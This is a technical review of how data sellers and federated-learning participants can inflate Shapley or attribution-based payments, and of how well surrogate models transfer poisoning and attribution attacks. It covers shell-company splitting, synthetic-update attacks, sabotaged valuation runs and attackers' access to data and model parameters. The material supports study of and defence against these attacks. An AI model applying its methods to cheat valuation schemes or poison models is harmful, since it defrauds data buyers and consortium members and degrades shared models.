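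This example proves that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and make splitting unprofitable. The Banzhaf value, which weights all combinations of the other accounts equally, removes the gain here. A's two accounts receive 1/4 each, the same total as before the split. But the payments then add up to only 3/4, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives A 2/3 again.

Splitting can also raise a seller's payment when the sellers' data are interchangeable. Suppose a model earns 50 with one batch of data, 75 with two, 87.5 with three and 93.75 with four. A and B hold two batches each, so each receives 46.9. If A registers a separate company for each of its batches, B contributes 75 when it comes first, 37.5 when it comes second and 18.75 when it comes last. B's payment, the average of these, falls to 43.75, and A's companies receive the remaining 50.

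Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises a seller's expected payment when successive gains in performance shrink by less each time. In the example, the gains are 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so they shrink by 25, then 12.5, then 6.25.

### Paying for examples instead of accounts

To fix this, Lee and colleagues compute a Shapley value for every training example and pay each seller the total for its examples. If the four batches are the units, each earns 23.4, and A receives 46.9 however many companies it registers. They prove that this is the only rule that meets five requirements. Four adapt the standard Shapley properties to groups, and the fifth is that a group's value must not depend on how the other sellers divide their data.

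The researchers tested the new rule on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. For Google and Sprite, they split each brand's 30 images into groups of 20 and 10. Under the usual rule, which treats each group as one player, Google and Sprite received larger royalties than Vodafone for images generated from a prompt for a Vodafone logo. Under the new rule, the split left the royalties essentially unchanged.

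The guarantee covers only regrouping a fixed set of examples. If A and B each hold one identical example and A submits a copy, each example earns 1/3 and A still gets 2/3. Lee and colleagues leave copying as an open problem. The rule also doesn't restore A's original half in Burnat and Davidson's example if A's data consist of two necessary examples. A receives 2/3 whether or not it splits its data between accounts, so it has no reason to open another account, but B gets less than it would if each seller counted once.

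Computing the payments still takes a lot of computation. The number of performance measurements in Lee and colleagues' approximation grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, and each measurement generally requires training a model on a different subset.

### Grouping copies before paying

Burnat and Davidson address copying by changing the units that receive a Shapley value. Their method has four steps:

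1. Link submissions that appear to be the same, using file fingerprints, similarity or records of origin.
2. Treat each linked group as one unit, usually by keeping a single copy of identical data.
3. Compute a Shapley value for each group.
4. Divide each group's payment among the accounts that contributed to it.

They prove that a seller gains nothing from a manipulation if it leaves the groups and their representative data unchanged and the seller's accounts together receive the same share of every group as its single account did. When these conditions hold only approximately, a second theorem bounds the gain by the sum of the errors from the division of payments, copies that escape their group, changes in the groups' values, and sampling. This bound doesn't cover manipulations that merge several of the seller's own groups.

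The researchers simulated a market of eight sellers with 60 examples each. The table gives the attacker's total payment as a multiple of what it would have been paid for acting honestly.

| Attack | Ordinary Shapley value | Groups based on origin or high similarity | Groups based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
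| Near-copies under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping stopped the attacks that used copies but had no effect on a plain split, because the separate accounts held different examples. A loose similarity threshold made the split more profitable, raising the multiple to 1.84. The loose threshold wrongly merged data from independent sellers, which gave the attacker's extra accounts a larger share of the merged payments.

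The right threshold also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10 features, similarity thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped near-copies, but on news articles, thresholds of 0.95 and above let the attacker collect 1.78 times its honest payment. Burnat and Davidson's method for estimating a safe range before deployment worked on one held-out image dataset. However, it assumes that near-copies differ from the originals by a particular kind of random noise, which may not be true when a seller paraphrases text or edits photographs.

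The two defences can work together if the market first groups copies and then pays each seller the sum for its groups. Burnat and Davidson describe this combination but don't claim a general guarantee for it, because a group may contain data from several owners. The submissions look the same whether one person sends identical data from two accounts or two people collected the data independently. To tell these cases apart, the market needs evidence of who controls the accounts, such as identity checks or payment details. A fee for each account would also limit splitting. In the example where A and B need each other, a second account raises A's share by 1/6 of the total and a third by only another 1/12, so a fee of 1/10 of the total would make the third account unprofitable.

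## A participant in federated training

Sellers get little or no access to the model, but in federated training, where institutions train a shared model without pooling their data, every participant receives the parameters as a matter of routine. Each round has three steps:

1. A server sends the current model to every participant.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, meaning the change in the parameters.
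3. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and applies the average to the shared model.

A participant has white-box access to the architecture and parameters. It can also work out the other participants' combined update by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the model between two consecutive rounds. It doesn't see their data or individual updates, and the server normally doesn't share the validation set.

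The server scores whole participants instead of single training examples. A common method is the federated Shapley value. In each round, the server applies different combinations of the participants' updates to the current model and measures how well each resulting model performs on the validation set. A participant's score for the round is the average effect of its update on performance over these combinations, and its final score is the sum of its round scores. The server therefore doesn't have to train a new model for every combination.

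### Generating the missing classes

In the attack by Gao and colleagues, the participant with the lowest score tries to raise it. Each participant holds images from only some of the classes, and the attacker adds a small batch of synthetic images from classes it lacks. It makes them with a decoder, a network that turns a list of numbers (the latent vector) into images. In every round, the attacker adjusts the latent vector to reduce the sum of three losses:

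- **Direction:** one minus the cosine of the angle between the synthetic images' gradient and a reference direction, such as the shared model's latest change. Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching uses the same formula with a different reference.
- **Size:** the difference in length between the same two lists of numbers, so that the update doesn't stand out.
- **Task:** the ordinary classification loss on the synthetic images, so that they still teach the model the missing classes.

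The attacker then trains on its real and synthetic images together and returns the resulting update, shrinking it first if it is too large.

The direction loss is printed with the wrong sign. A gradient points towards higher loss, while the shared model's latest change should point towards lower loss. An attacker who aligned the gradient with that change would undo the model's recent progress. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

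The decoder is a form of auxiliary data because it was already trained on the same kind of images as the task. An attacker with no photographs of trucks can generate some because the decoder has learned from other people's. The threat model omits this data and includes only the attacker's own data and the shared model.

Decoders for everyday photographs are easy to find, but a hospital with no scans of a rare disease would need a decoder trained on such scans, which is much harder to get. Gao and colleagues note that the synthetic images don't have to look realistic, since only their gradients matter, so a poorer decoder might be enough. They report no test with a decoder from a different domain.

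### Results with ten participants

The main experiments had ten participants with about 3,000 images each. Without the attack, the attacker ranked last in all nine settings.

| Dataset and network | Share without attack | Share with attack | Rank with attack | Change in model accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 2 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.076 | 6 | +7.1 |
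| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.000 | 0.116 | 4 | −1.9 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.074 | 6 | −0.9 |
| FashionMNIST, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 7 | −4.4 |
| FashionMNIST, VGG16 | 0.000 | 0.107 | 5 | −3.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.093 | 6 | −2.9 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 7 | +2.1 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 6 | −2.4 |

The attacker's rank rose in all nine settings, but the jump to second place was unusual. The attacker reached the top five in only three settings, and its share exceeded 0.1, the value under an equal split, in four.

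The zeros come from rescaling. The researchers subtract the lowest score from every participant's score and then scale the results to add up to one, so whoever is last gets zero. By that rule, the 0.055 for a last-placed attacker should also be zero, but it may be an average over runs in which the attacker wasn't always last. Either way, the rank is a better guide to the attack's effect than the ratio of the two shares.

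A participant that already ranked high gained little from the attack. Low-ranked participants have more missing classes to fill and more room to rise.

Gao and colleagues also adapted the two attacks designed for data sellers. An attacker who started in last place reached sixth with the Shadow Attack, eighth with the Outlier Attack, and fourth with their own new attack. An attacker who started in second place fell in rank with either older attack. These older attacks raise the scores of individual examples, but here the server scores an update that mixes the effects of thousands of examples. The shared model was also less accurate under the Outlier Attack (67% to 69%) than under the new attack (73% to 77%).

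Geometric filtering, a standard defence, discards updates that lie far from most of the others. In the three settings tested, at most 2% of the discarded updates came from the attacker, and the rest came from honest participants. Picking one of the ten participants at random would identify the attacker 10% of the time. The filter did worse than chance, probably because the attacker deliberately moves its update towards the average, while honest participants with unusual data don't.

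### The loss of accuracy

Gao and colleagues say the attack leaves overall accuracy nearly unchanged, but they never give a value for the small tolerance in their formal definition. On FashionMNIST with WRN-28-10, accuracy fell from 64.45% to 60.07%, and it fell by more than two points in three other settings. The seven-point rise on CIFAR-10 would also exceed any small tolerance.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Two of the paper's comparisons start the attack from the same three ranks, yet its reported accuracy differs between them by up to three points. If ordinary variation is that large, the attack may have caused little of the 4.4-point loss, but the experiments are also too noisy to show that it preserves accuracy. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the attack reduces accuracy much less than crude poisoning, such as training on wrong labels, which usually lowers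 it by 7 to 14 points.

### Whether the attacker sees the honest updates

Under the threat model, the attacker cannot see other participants' updates, so it has to use the difference between two consecutive shared models as its reference direction. But the full algorithm, as described, uses the median of the honest updates in the current round as the reference, and checks the attacker's update against those honest updates before sending it.

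An ordinary participant couldn't compute the median of a round's honest updates, because the other participants don't produce those updates until they finish training, and they send them only to the server. The paper doesn't say which of the two references produced its results, and it doesn't compare them. If it used the median, its results apply to an attacker with considerably more access than the threat model allows.

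In unusual cases, an attacker can see the other participants' updates before sending its own. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume this access in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They suggest that the attacker might host the server or eavesdrop with the help of a network provider, and they call this a hypothetical worst case.

There is better evidence that an attacker does not need the honest updates. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant that stores the last few shared models, predicts the next change and submits the prediction as its own update. If a single parameter has moved from 0 to 2 to 3, its steps are halving, so the attack predicts a step of 0.5. For a large model, the attack makes this prediction using an estimate of the Hessian's effect. When the prediction looks unreliable, the attacker submits the previous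 round's change with a little noise added.

This attacker knows the scoring method but not the validation set or anybody else's update. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, the attacker rose from last place to second out of ten. The shared model's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points across the 45 combinations of data and scoring method. The attack also saves computing time. On one network, a prediction took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for honest training.

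### Manipulation or contribution

The participant in *ACE* is plainly cheating, because it collects credit for repeating what the others have taught the model. The attack with synthetic images is harder to judge. If a participant generates pictures of trucks that make the shared model better at recognising trucks, that participant has arguably contributed something.

Gao and colleagues' own theory makes this problem worse for them. They attribute the higher score to the synthetic images pushing the model in a direction that improves its performance, which the server rewards. If so, the score is measuring what it was designed to measure. Pejo and colleagues reach this conclusion about one of their own attacks, in which a participant optimises its update directly for its score. The update also lowers the shared model's loss, and they write that the attacker "does deserve the elevated score".

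That conclusion is too generous in their case, because the attacker had the server's entire test set and designed its update to reduce the loss on it. A lower loss on those examples is therefore weak evidence that the model will do better on new ones.

Whether a consortium can object to synthetic images depends on what it is paying for. If it pays for accuracy, it has no obvious complaint when generated images raise accuracy. But a consortium of hospitals may be paying for real cases that nobody else has. Images from a public decoder don't provide those, and the server could have generated such images itself for almost nothing.

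The scoring method also does not distinguish between speeding up training and improving its result. Nine honest participants might eventually reach the same accuracy without the tenth, but a score that adds up the gains from each round would still credit the tenth for every step it helped. Comparing the final model with one trained entirely without the tenth participant would reveal this, but would require another training run.

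On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, accuracy rose by seven points, and if the attack caused the rise, the attacker earned its larger share. But on FashionMNIST with the same network, the attacker's share rose from 0 to 0.089 while the model got worse, so the score clearly failed there, whatever the consortium is paying for.

### Misreporting data during valuation

A participant can also train honestly and cheat only when the server measures the value of its data. The data overvaluation attack, published in 2025, works because only the participant can see which data it uses. If the server values data by training extra models on different parts of it, the participant can follow instructions in some of these runs and use bad data in others.

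For example, suppose A holds two batches of data and B holds one. A model scores 60 with any one batch, 80 with any two and 90 with all three. If the server computes a Shapley value for each batch, each is worth 30, so A gets 60. A batch's value depends partly on how much better the model trained on all three batches scores than the model trained without that batch. A therefore gains if the model does badly when the server asks for one trained on B's batch and only one of A's.

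If A secretly contributes nothing useful in those two runs, the runs score 60 instead of 80, A's total rises to 66.7, and B's falls from 30 to 23.3. The final model is unaffected because A uses all its real data to train it.

The proposed remedy, Truth-Shapley, first values each participant as a whole and then divides that value among its batches. In the example, A scores 80 alone and adds 30 to B's 60, so it receives the average of 80 and 30, which is 55. A now uses all its data in every run it joins, and a better result in any of those runs raises its payment, so sabotage can only lower that payment. The guarantee is Bayesian, meaning that honesty gives a participant the highest payment on average, given what it believes about the others' data.

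*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) uses *truthful* in a similar sense. It notes that a rule giving everyone zero would be truthful in the weakest sense, since lying gains nothing, and so argues for rules under which honesty is strictly better. The paper's guarantee for a participant depends on the other participants being honest.

A can also exploit a scheme that values each participant as a whole. If it registers its two batches as separate participants, it gets 60 again instead of 55. Lee and colleagues describe this shell company attack. The two companies could then also sabotage the runs that include only one of them and collect 66.7.

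### When participants report their own scores

Many consortia use secure aggregation, which reveals the sum of the updates to the server but hides each individual update. It protects private data and would also keep an eavesdropper from seeing the honest updates. But every participant receives the shared model, so a malicious participant would still have the information needed for the attack in *ACE*.

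Secure aggregation also prevents the server from computing the federated Shapley value, which requires individual updates. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, explain that leave-one-out scores can still be computed, but only by the participant, which subtracts its own update from the shared model and measures the difference. The server has to give the participant the test set and trust the score it reports. A dishonest participant can make up a score, and it now also has the test set, which Pejo and colleagues' attacker needed in full to raise its own score.

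Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a score called Everybody-Else. Each participant reports how much all the others together improve the model, and a participant's own score depends only on the others' reports. Each of those reports includes the scored participant's contribution but leaves out the reporter's own, so the total reflects the scored participant's contribution more than anyone else's.

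This prevents a participant from directly inflating its own score, but the final step rescales all the scores to a fixed total. If three participants honestly report equal numbers, each gets a third. If one instead reports that the others added nothing, their scores halve before rescaling while its own stays the same, so it ends up with half the total. It can do this without knowing anything about the model or the data.

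## How closely a surrogate's attribution scores match the target's

A federated participant receives the target model itself, but most outsiders have to compute an attack on a surrogate and hope that it works on the target. Demontis and colleagues derived how much of the effect survives. Suppose an attacker can change the pixels of one training image by a total distance ε and wants to raise the target's validation loss. Let g be the list of rates at which that loss would change, after retraining, as each pixel changes. (This is P from Koh and Liang's attack, divided by the number of training examples.) Let ĝ be the same list computed on the surrogate. An attacker who knows g moves the pixels in that direction and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. An attacker who follows ĝ achieves a fraction R of that increase:

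R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. For an image with two pixels, if the target's gradient g is (3, 4) and the surrogate's gradient ĝ is (4, 3), R is 0.96 and the attack keeps 96% of its effect. A surrogate gradient ten times as large, (40, 30), works just as well. If ĝ is (4, −3), R is 0 and the attack has no effect. Koh and Liang's attack moves every pixel by the same step, so it uses only the signs in ĝ. It would keep its full effect with (4, 3), but would slightly lower the loss with (4, −3).

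The damage also depends on the length of g, which is a property of the target. More complex models, which can fit their training data more closely, tend to have longer gradients and so are easier to attack. Developers often limit complexity through regularisation, which penalises large parameters.

Demontis and colleagues poisoned classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, adding up to 125 poisoned images to 500 clean ones. The best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target, so it helps an attacker to know how strongly the developer regularises the target. For attacks that alter test images instead, simple surrogates generally worked best. Poison crafted on some surrogates was stronger than poison crafted on the target itself, because the search for the best pixels is less likely to stop at a poor solution on a smoother model.

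The poisoning experiments used only simple classifiers as surrogates. Neural networks appeared only as targets, and they resisted poison computed on strongly regularised linear surrogates. Gradient alignment describes changes to a single image, but an attacker who has to choose among thousands of examples needs the surrogate and target to rank them similarly.

### Random seeds

An attacker who has the developer's data, code and settings but not the random seed will still train a different model. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) varied the starting parameters, data order and batch size one at a time between runs, and the scores were very sensitive to all three. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), noise often dominated the scores. Starting parameters caused more of this noise than batch composition did, and larger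 models amplified the noise.

Averaging over several surrogates reduces the noise in the attacker's scores but not in the target's. Suppose that half of the variation in scores is the same in every run and the other half is random. Scores from two runs then have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging ten surrogates raises the correlation with a single target run to 0.67, and no number of surrogates can raise it above 0.71, because the target's noise remains. If the developer also averages ten target runs, the correlation rises to 0.91. *TRAK* reports that averaging over models significantly improves its scores. By this calculation, averaging should also make those scores easier for an attacker to predict.

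*dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for attribution, found that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of most methods varied little across five seeds, both for a small network on digits and for a ResNet-9 on photographs. The LDS measures the quality of attribution scores. To compute it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's loss by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. This finding is compatible with results that show a much larger effect of seeds, because the average quality of the scores can stay the same while individual scores change.

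Some researchers have responded by changing what the scores should predict. *f-INE* (2025) builds the randomness of training into its definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the data affect the distribution of outputs across training runs. It finds training examples that drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean. Aiming at the distribution is also more realistic for a poisoner, who rarely knows which seed the victim will use.

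### Model size and architecture

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well small models predict the effect of training data on large ones. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Losses at 57 million parameters correlated highly with losses at 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less computation. The correlation sometimes held even when the small models did no better than guessing on the test. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable predictors on two of the six test sets, both of them question-answering sets.

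Those experiments compare whole datasets, while an attacker usually has to compare single examples. Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on image classifiers of different widths and used them to predict the widest model's losses. On ImageNet, where the models ranged from 242,000 to 181 million parameters, the LDS was 0.21 with the widest model's own scores and at least 0.19 with any smaller model's. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the surrogate was more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

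An LDS of 0.2 is low, which Khaddaj and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in current methods and to randomness in retraining. An LDS this low also doesn't determine how well the models' scores agree with each other, because two sets of predictions that each have a correlation of 0.2 with the real losses could be nearly identical or unrelated. In the cases the paper displays, the most helpful and most harmful images overlapped heavily across model sizes, which suggests that the models agree at least about extreme examples. But every surrogate was trained on the target's training set and shared its basic architecture, so these results are close to a best case for an attacker.

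*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) presents IProX, which builds a surrogate by compressing the target model and then adjusting the result to match the target's gradients and outputs. These surrogates chose fine-tuning data better than ready-made small models from the same family did. IProX needs the target's parameters, so it saves computation for someone who already has white-box access but doesn't help an outsider.

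Most of the evidence on differences in architecture comes from attacks rather than direct comparisons of scores. These attacks worked better between similar networks than between different ones. A failed attack doesn't prove that the two models rank examples differently, since the attack also needs the right pixel changes. Luo and colleagues, who needed only a ranking, had more success across families of language models.

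### Training samples and auxiliary data

TRAK provides some evidence about how changing the training sample affects attribution scores. It trains each of its models on a different random half of the data. The formula is valid only for examples a model trained on, so each model contributes scores only for its own half. The averaged scores still predicted the behaviour of models trained on larger shares of the data, though somewhat less accurately.

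Random halves of one dataset are much better substitutes than an outsider is likely to have. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of how attackers can collude, identify four things that help an attack transfer:

- high-quality auxiliary data, ideally overlapping with the training data
- auxiliary data with a similar distribution to the training data
- a surrogate that behaves like the target
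- a surrogate with a similar architecture

The effects in this framework come from research on attacks against finished models, such as membership inference, and the framework doesn't apply them to poisoning or attribution. It also gives only the direction of each effect. Better auxiliary data should help an attacker predict attribution scores too, but the framework can't be used to estimate how much less accurate the predictions would be if, say, a tenth of the data came from the wrong source.

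Demontis and colleagues measured the effect of having less data, again for attacks on finished models. Surrogates trained on about 1,200 digits, none of them in the target's training set, were roughly as useful for altering test images as surrogates trained on 5,900. A simple classifier that tells two digits apart needs little data, so having less may matter more for larger models.

### The validation set

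In the one-parameter model, whose fitted value is 4, moving the validation point from 5 to 4.5 halves every influence score and keeps their order. Moving it to 3 reverses the order. An attacker who substitutes another validation set therefore needs to know roughly where the real validation points lie relative to the model's predictions.

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, studied smaller changes. They added random noise to the validation points used to compute Shapley values for a classifier that labels a point according to its five nearest training examples. The noise changed which training examples were nearest. The Shapley values moved towards zero and fewer were positive, on artificial data and six real datasets. Noise in validation points near the boundary between classes mainly narrowed the spread of the values, while noise elsewhere mainly reduced the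 number of positive ones.

Shen and colleagues measured the spread and sign of the values, but not whether their order changed. A seller paid in proportion to the value would earn less because of such noise, but one paid by rank might lose nothing. The proposed correction rescales the noisy values to match those from a clean validation set, so it cannot help a seller who has never had that set.

### The attribution method

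An attacker with the right model may still compute the wrong kind of score. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents in each case. Gradient-based methods had almost no rank correlation with methods based on text similarity. This pattern changed little across models, so a seller who can only compare texts has little chance of predicting a gradient-based ranking.

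The results within the gradient family matter more here, because the Shadow Attack uses Grad-Dot in place of other gradient methods. On average, the rank correlation between the influence function and simpler gradient methods was negligible. Yet when Schoenegger and Roth used one gradient method's scores to predict which of two documents another would rank higher, accuracy was usually above 75%. For one pair of gradient methods on a general instruction dataset, it was only 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

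The way the test is fitted suggests an explanation that is worse for an attacker. For each test example, the test learns a single weight that links the two methods' scores, and this weight can be negative. If the methods rank four documents in opposite orders, the test learns a negative weight and predicts every pair correctly. If this happens on half of the test examples and the methods agree perfectly on the other half, the average rank correlation is 0 and the accuracy is 100%. An attacker who raised the Grad-Dot score would then move the buyer's score the wrong way half the time. The Shadow Attack's success suggests that this was not common on its image classifiers, but a seller who faces an unfamiliar method cannot assume that raising one score will raise the other.

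### Three sources of error

A surrogate's score can be wrong because it differs from the target's score, because the formula doesn't predict real retraining, or because the altered data change the model. The one-parameter model shows all three errors. The data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the test point is at 5, and a seller with a surrogate at 3 has moved its point from 10 to 11. The table shows how much removing the seller's point should raise the test loss.

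| Source of the figure | Increase in test loss |
|---|---|
| Formula on the surrogate (fit 3) | 4.00 |
| Formula on the original target (fit 4) | 1.75 |
| Formula on the target after it trains on the altered point (fit 4.25) | 1.27 |
| Actual retraining without the point | 4.22 |

The surrogate's estimate is close to the real change only because its errors happen to cancel. Using the surrogate adds 2.25 to the estimate, and ignoring the effect of the altered point adds another 0.48, but the formula itself underestimates the real change by 2.95.

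Which errors matter depends on the attack. If the developer pays by influence scores, the seller's income depends on the 1.27, and is unaffected by how poorly the formula predicts the results of retraining. A poisoner wants to change what the model does, so all three errors matter, as does the additivity loss from treating examples separately.

The influence-function formula's error grows during training. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five doubtful assumptions behind influence functions and finds ways to address four. The fifth is that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the final parameters. Along a given direction in parameter space, each training step multiplies a small difference between two runs by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss.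 After 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 shrinks the difference to 0.5% of its original size, while a curvature of −1 makes it 117 times larger. Deep networks have directions of both positive and negative curvature, so Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effects of a limited amount of fine-tuning, not of full retraining. This fits Infusion's results, which were generally better when the edited data arrived late in training.

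Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error of attribution methods that follow the whole training run. They left one example out of a single training step, finished the run and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. Earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, but large models are usually trained with AdamW, which uses past gradients to adjust the step size for each parameter. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes.

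| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
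| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

These predictions use the target's own training record rather than a surrogate's. At the higher learning rates, three of the four settings have correlations below 0.3 even with the right formula. A poisoner in those settings would gain little from replacing a good surrogate with the target itself, because most of the error would remain.

### How much error an attacker can tolerate

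High scores can be useful on average even when many are misleading. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or state a particular fact. This let them check whether a model had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences, and then whether influence functions found those sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself.

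An attacker who alters a hundred examples can tolerate many bad choices. Suppose the surrogate's and target's scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Only about 13% of the surrogate's top 1% of examples would also be in the target's top 1%. But the surrogate's top 1% would have target scores that average half as far above the mean as those of the target's own top 1%, giving the attacker half of the possible advantage. Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the figures will differ. An attacker who must promote one particular example or flip one particular prediction can't rely on this average.

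An auditor checking whether a trainer reported one vendor's score honestly needs much more accuracy than an attacker who only needs a ranking. At the same correlation of 0.5, knowing an example's score on one model leaves 87% of the uncertainty about its score on the other. If payments depend on the score, the auditor also needs its size to be right. Honest runs with different seeds can disagree this much, so an auditor who retrains the model and gets a different score has not shown that the trainer cheated. The auditor would need the original training record or enough repeated runs to know how much honest scores vary.

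## Who has this access in practice

An attack is a practical danger only if somebody has the access it assumes. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2023 survey for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, in which 271 practitioners reported what people outside their organisations could access.

| What an outsider might reach | Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
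| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some respondents skipped questions or limited access to employees and clients. Only 1.8% gave outsiders access to all four, while 25.1% gave them none. The researchers didn't recruit people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and a third of the respondents came from companies with fewer than 50 employees. The figures therefore describe ordinary companies better than they describe the leading AI developers.

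### Parameters

The people who run a training system can read the model's parameters, and so can anyone who breaks into it. Participants in federated training receive the parameters by design. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. They call this realistic for an insider or a compromised training service, but give no evidence of how often either attacks.

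Even an insider who wants to poison a model must alter the data before training, when the target's final parameters don't exist yet. In the poisoning experiments by Li and colleagues, the victim starts from its own random parameters, so the attacker has to prepare the poisoned examples on another copy of the model. An insider can make a very good surrogate by running the developer's code on the developer's data, but still can't use the target itself. A dishonest trainer who manipulates attribution scores doesn't have this problem, because they control the finished model.

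Anyone can have white-box access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Many companies build on third-party models. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned such models, and 24.3% said they used none. The question didn't separate models with public parameters from those that a company can fine-tune only through a service. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 250 million downloads for the four most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, though a download doesn't show that anybody built a product.

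An attacker who knows which open model a company will fine-tune has the architecture and the starting parameters, but not the parameters that fine-tuning produces. The attacker can still imitate the fine-tuning to choose sets of examples, as the outcome-only attacker in *Pick Your Poison* does. Those sets transferred poorly to other models, so a company that names its base model gives such an attacker useful information.

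### Training data

Complete training data is much harder to get than parameters, except from fully open projects. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the developers of Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their data sources and filtering tools. An attacker can therefore test in advance whether a poisoned document would pass the filters.

Most developers are less open. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) says that developers rarely disclose their data recipes, such as how much text comes from each kind of source. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) gives the examples of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are public but whose fine-tuning data is not. Neither paper counts how many developers disclose their data.

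Both papers try to recover some of this information from the parameters. Morris and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. They search a public text collection for documents whose combined training updates would move the base model towards the fine-tuned one. The method resembles Grad-Dot but uses the difference between the two models instead of the test-loss gradient.

They tested the method on GPT-2 text classifiers, selecting 1,000 Wikipedia passages and training a new model on them. For news topics, the new model was 80% accurate, compared with 66% for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method therefore closed about 64% of the gap between random and real data, but only 41% and 33% on the other two datasets. The selected passages can partly substitute for the training data, but their vocabulary was only slightly closer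 to the original than that of random passages.

WARP estimates what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each kind of source. It blends the parameters of the base and fine-tuned models to create a series of intermediate models, then measures how strongly examples of each kind would push these towards the fine-tuned one. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10.4 points for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4 points. The conditions were easy because the sources were categories within a single dataset, such as news topics, and the researchers had labelled examples of each.

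An attacker could use either method to improve auxiliary data, but neither recovers the original examples. Both also require the base model and the fine-tuned parameters, so they don't work on a model available only through queries. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a more aggressive method that uses reinforcement learning to detect and reconstruct training text. It detected training data better than membership inference methods that only observe the model. Publishing parameters may therefore reveal more about the training data than developers expect.

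### The data distribution

An attacker who lacks the exact training examples may still be able to draw similar ones. This is easiest for models trained on web text, because many developers start from the same public archive, Common Crawl. It supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the Olmo 3 models, and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb. An outsider can download a representative sample of these collections. Commercial developers may use their own crawlers and filters, so the same sample may represent their data less well.

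Among the survey respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, and about 17% got more than half of their data from public sources. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data.

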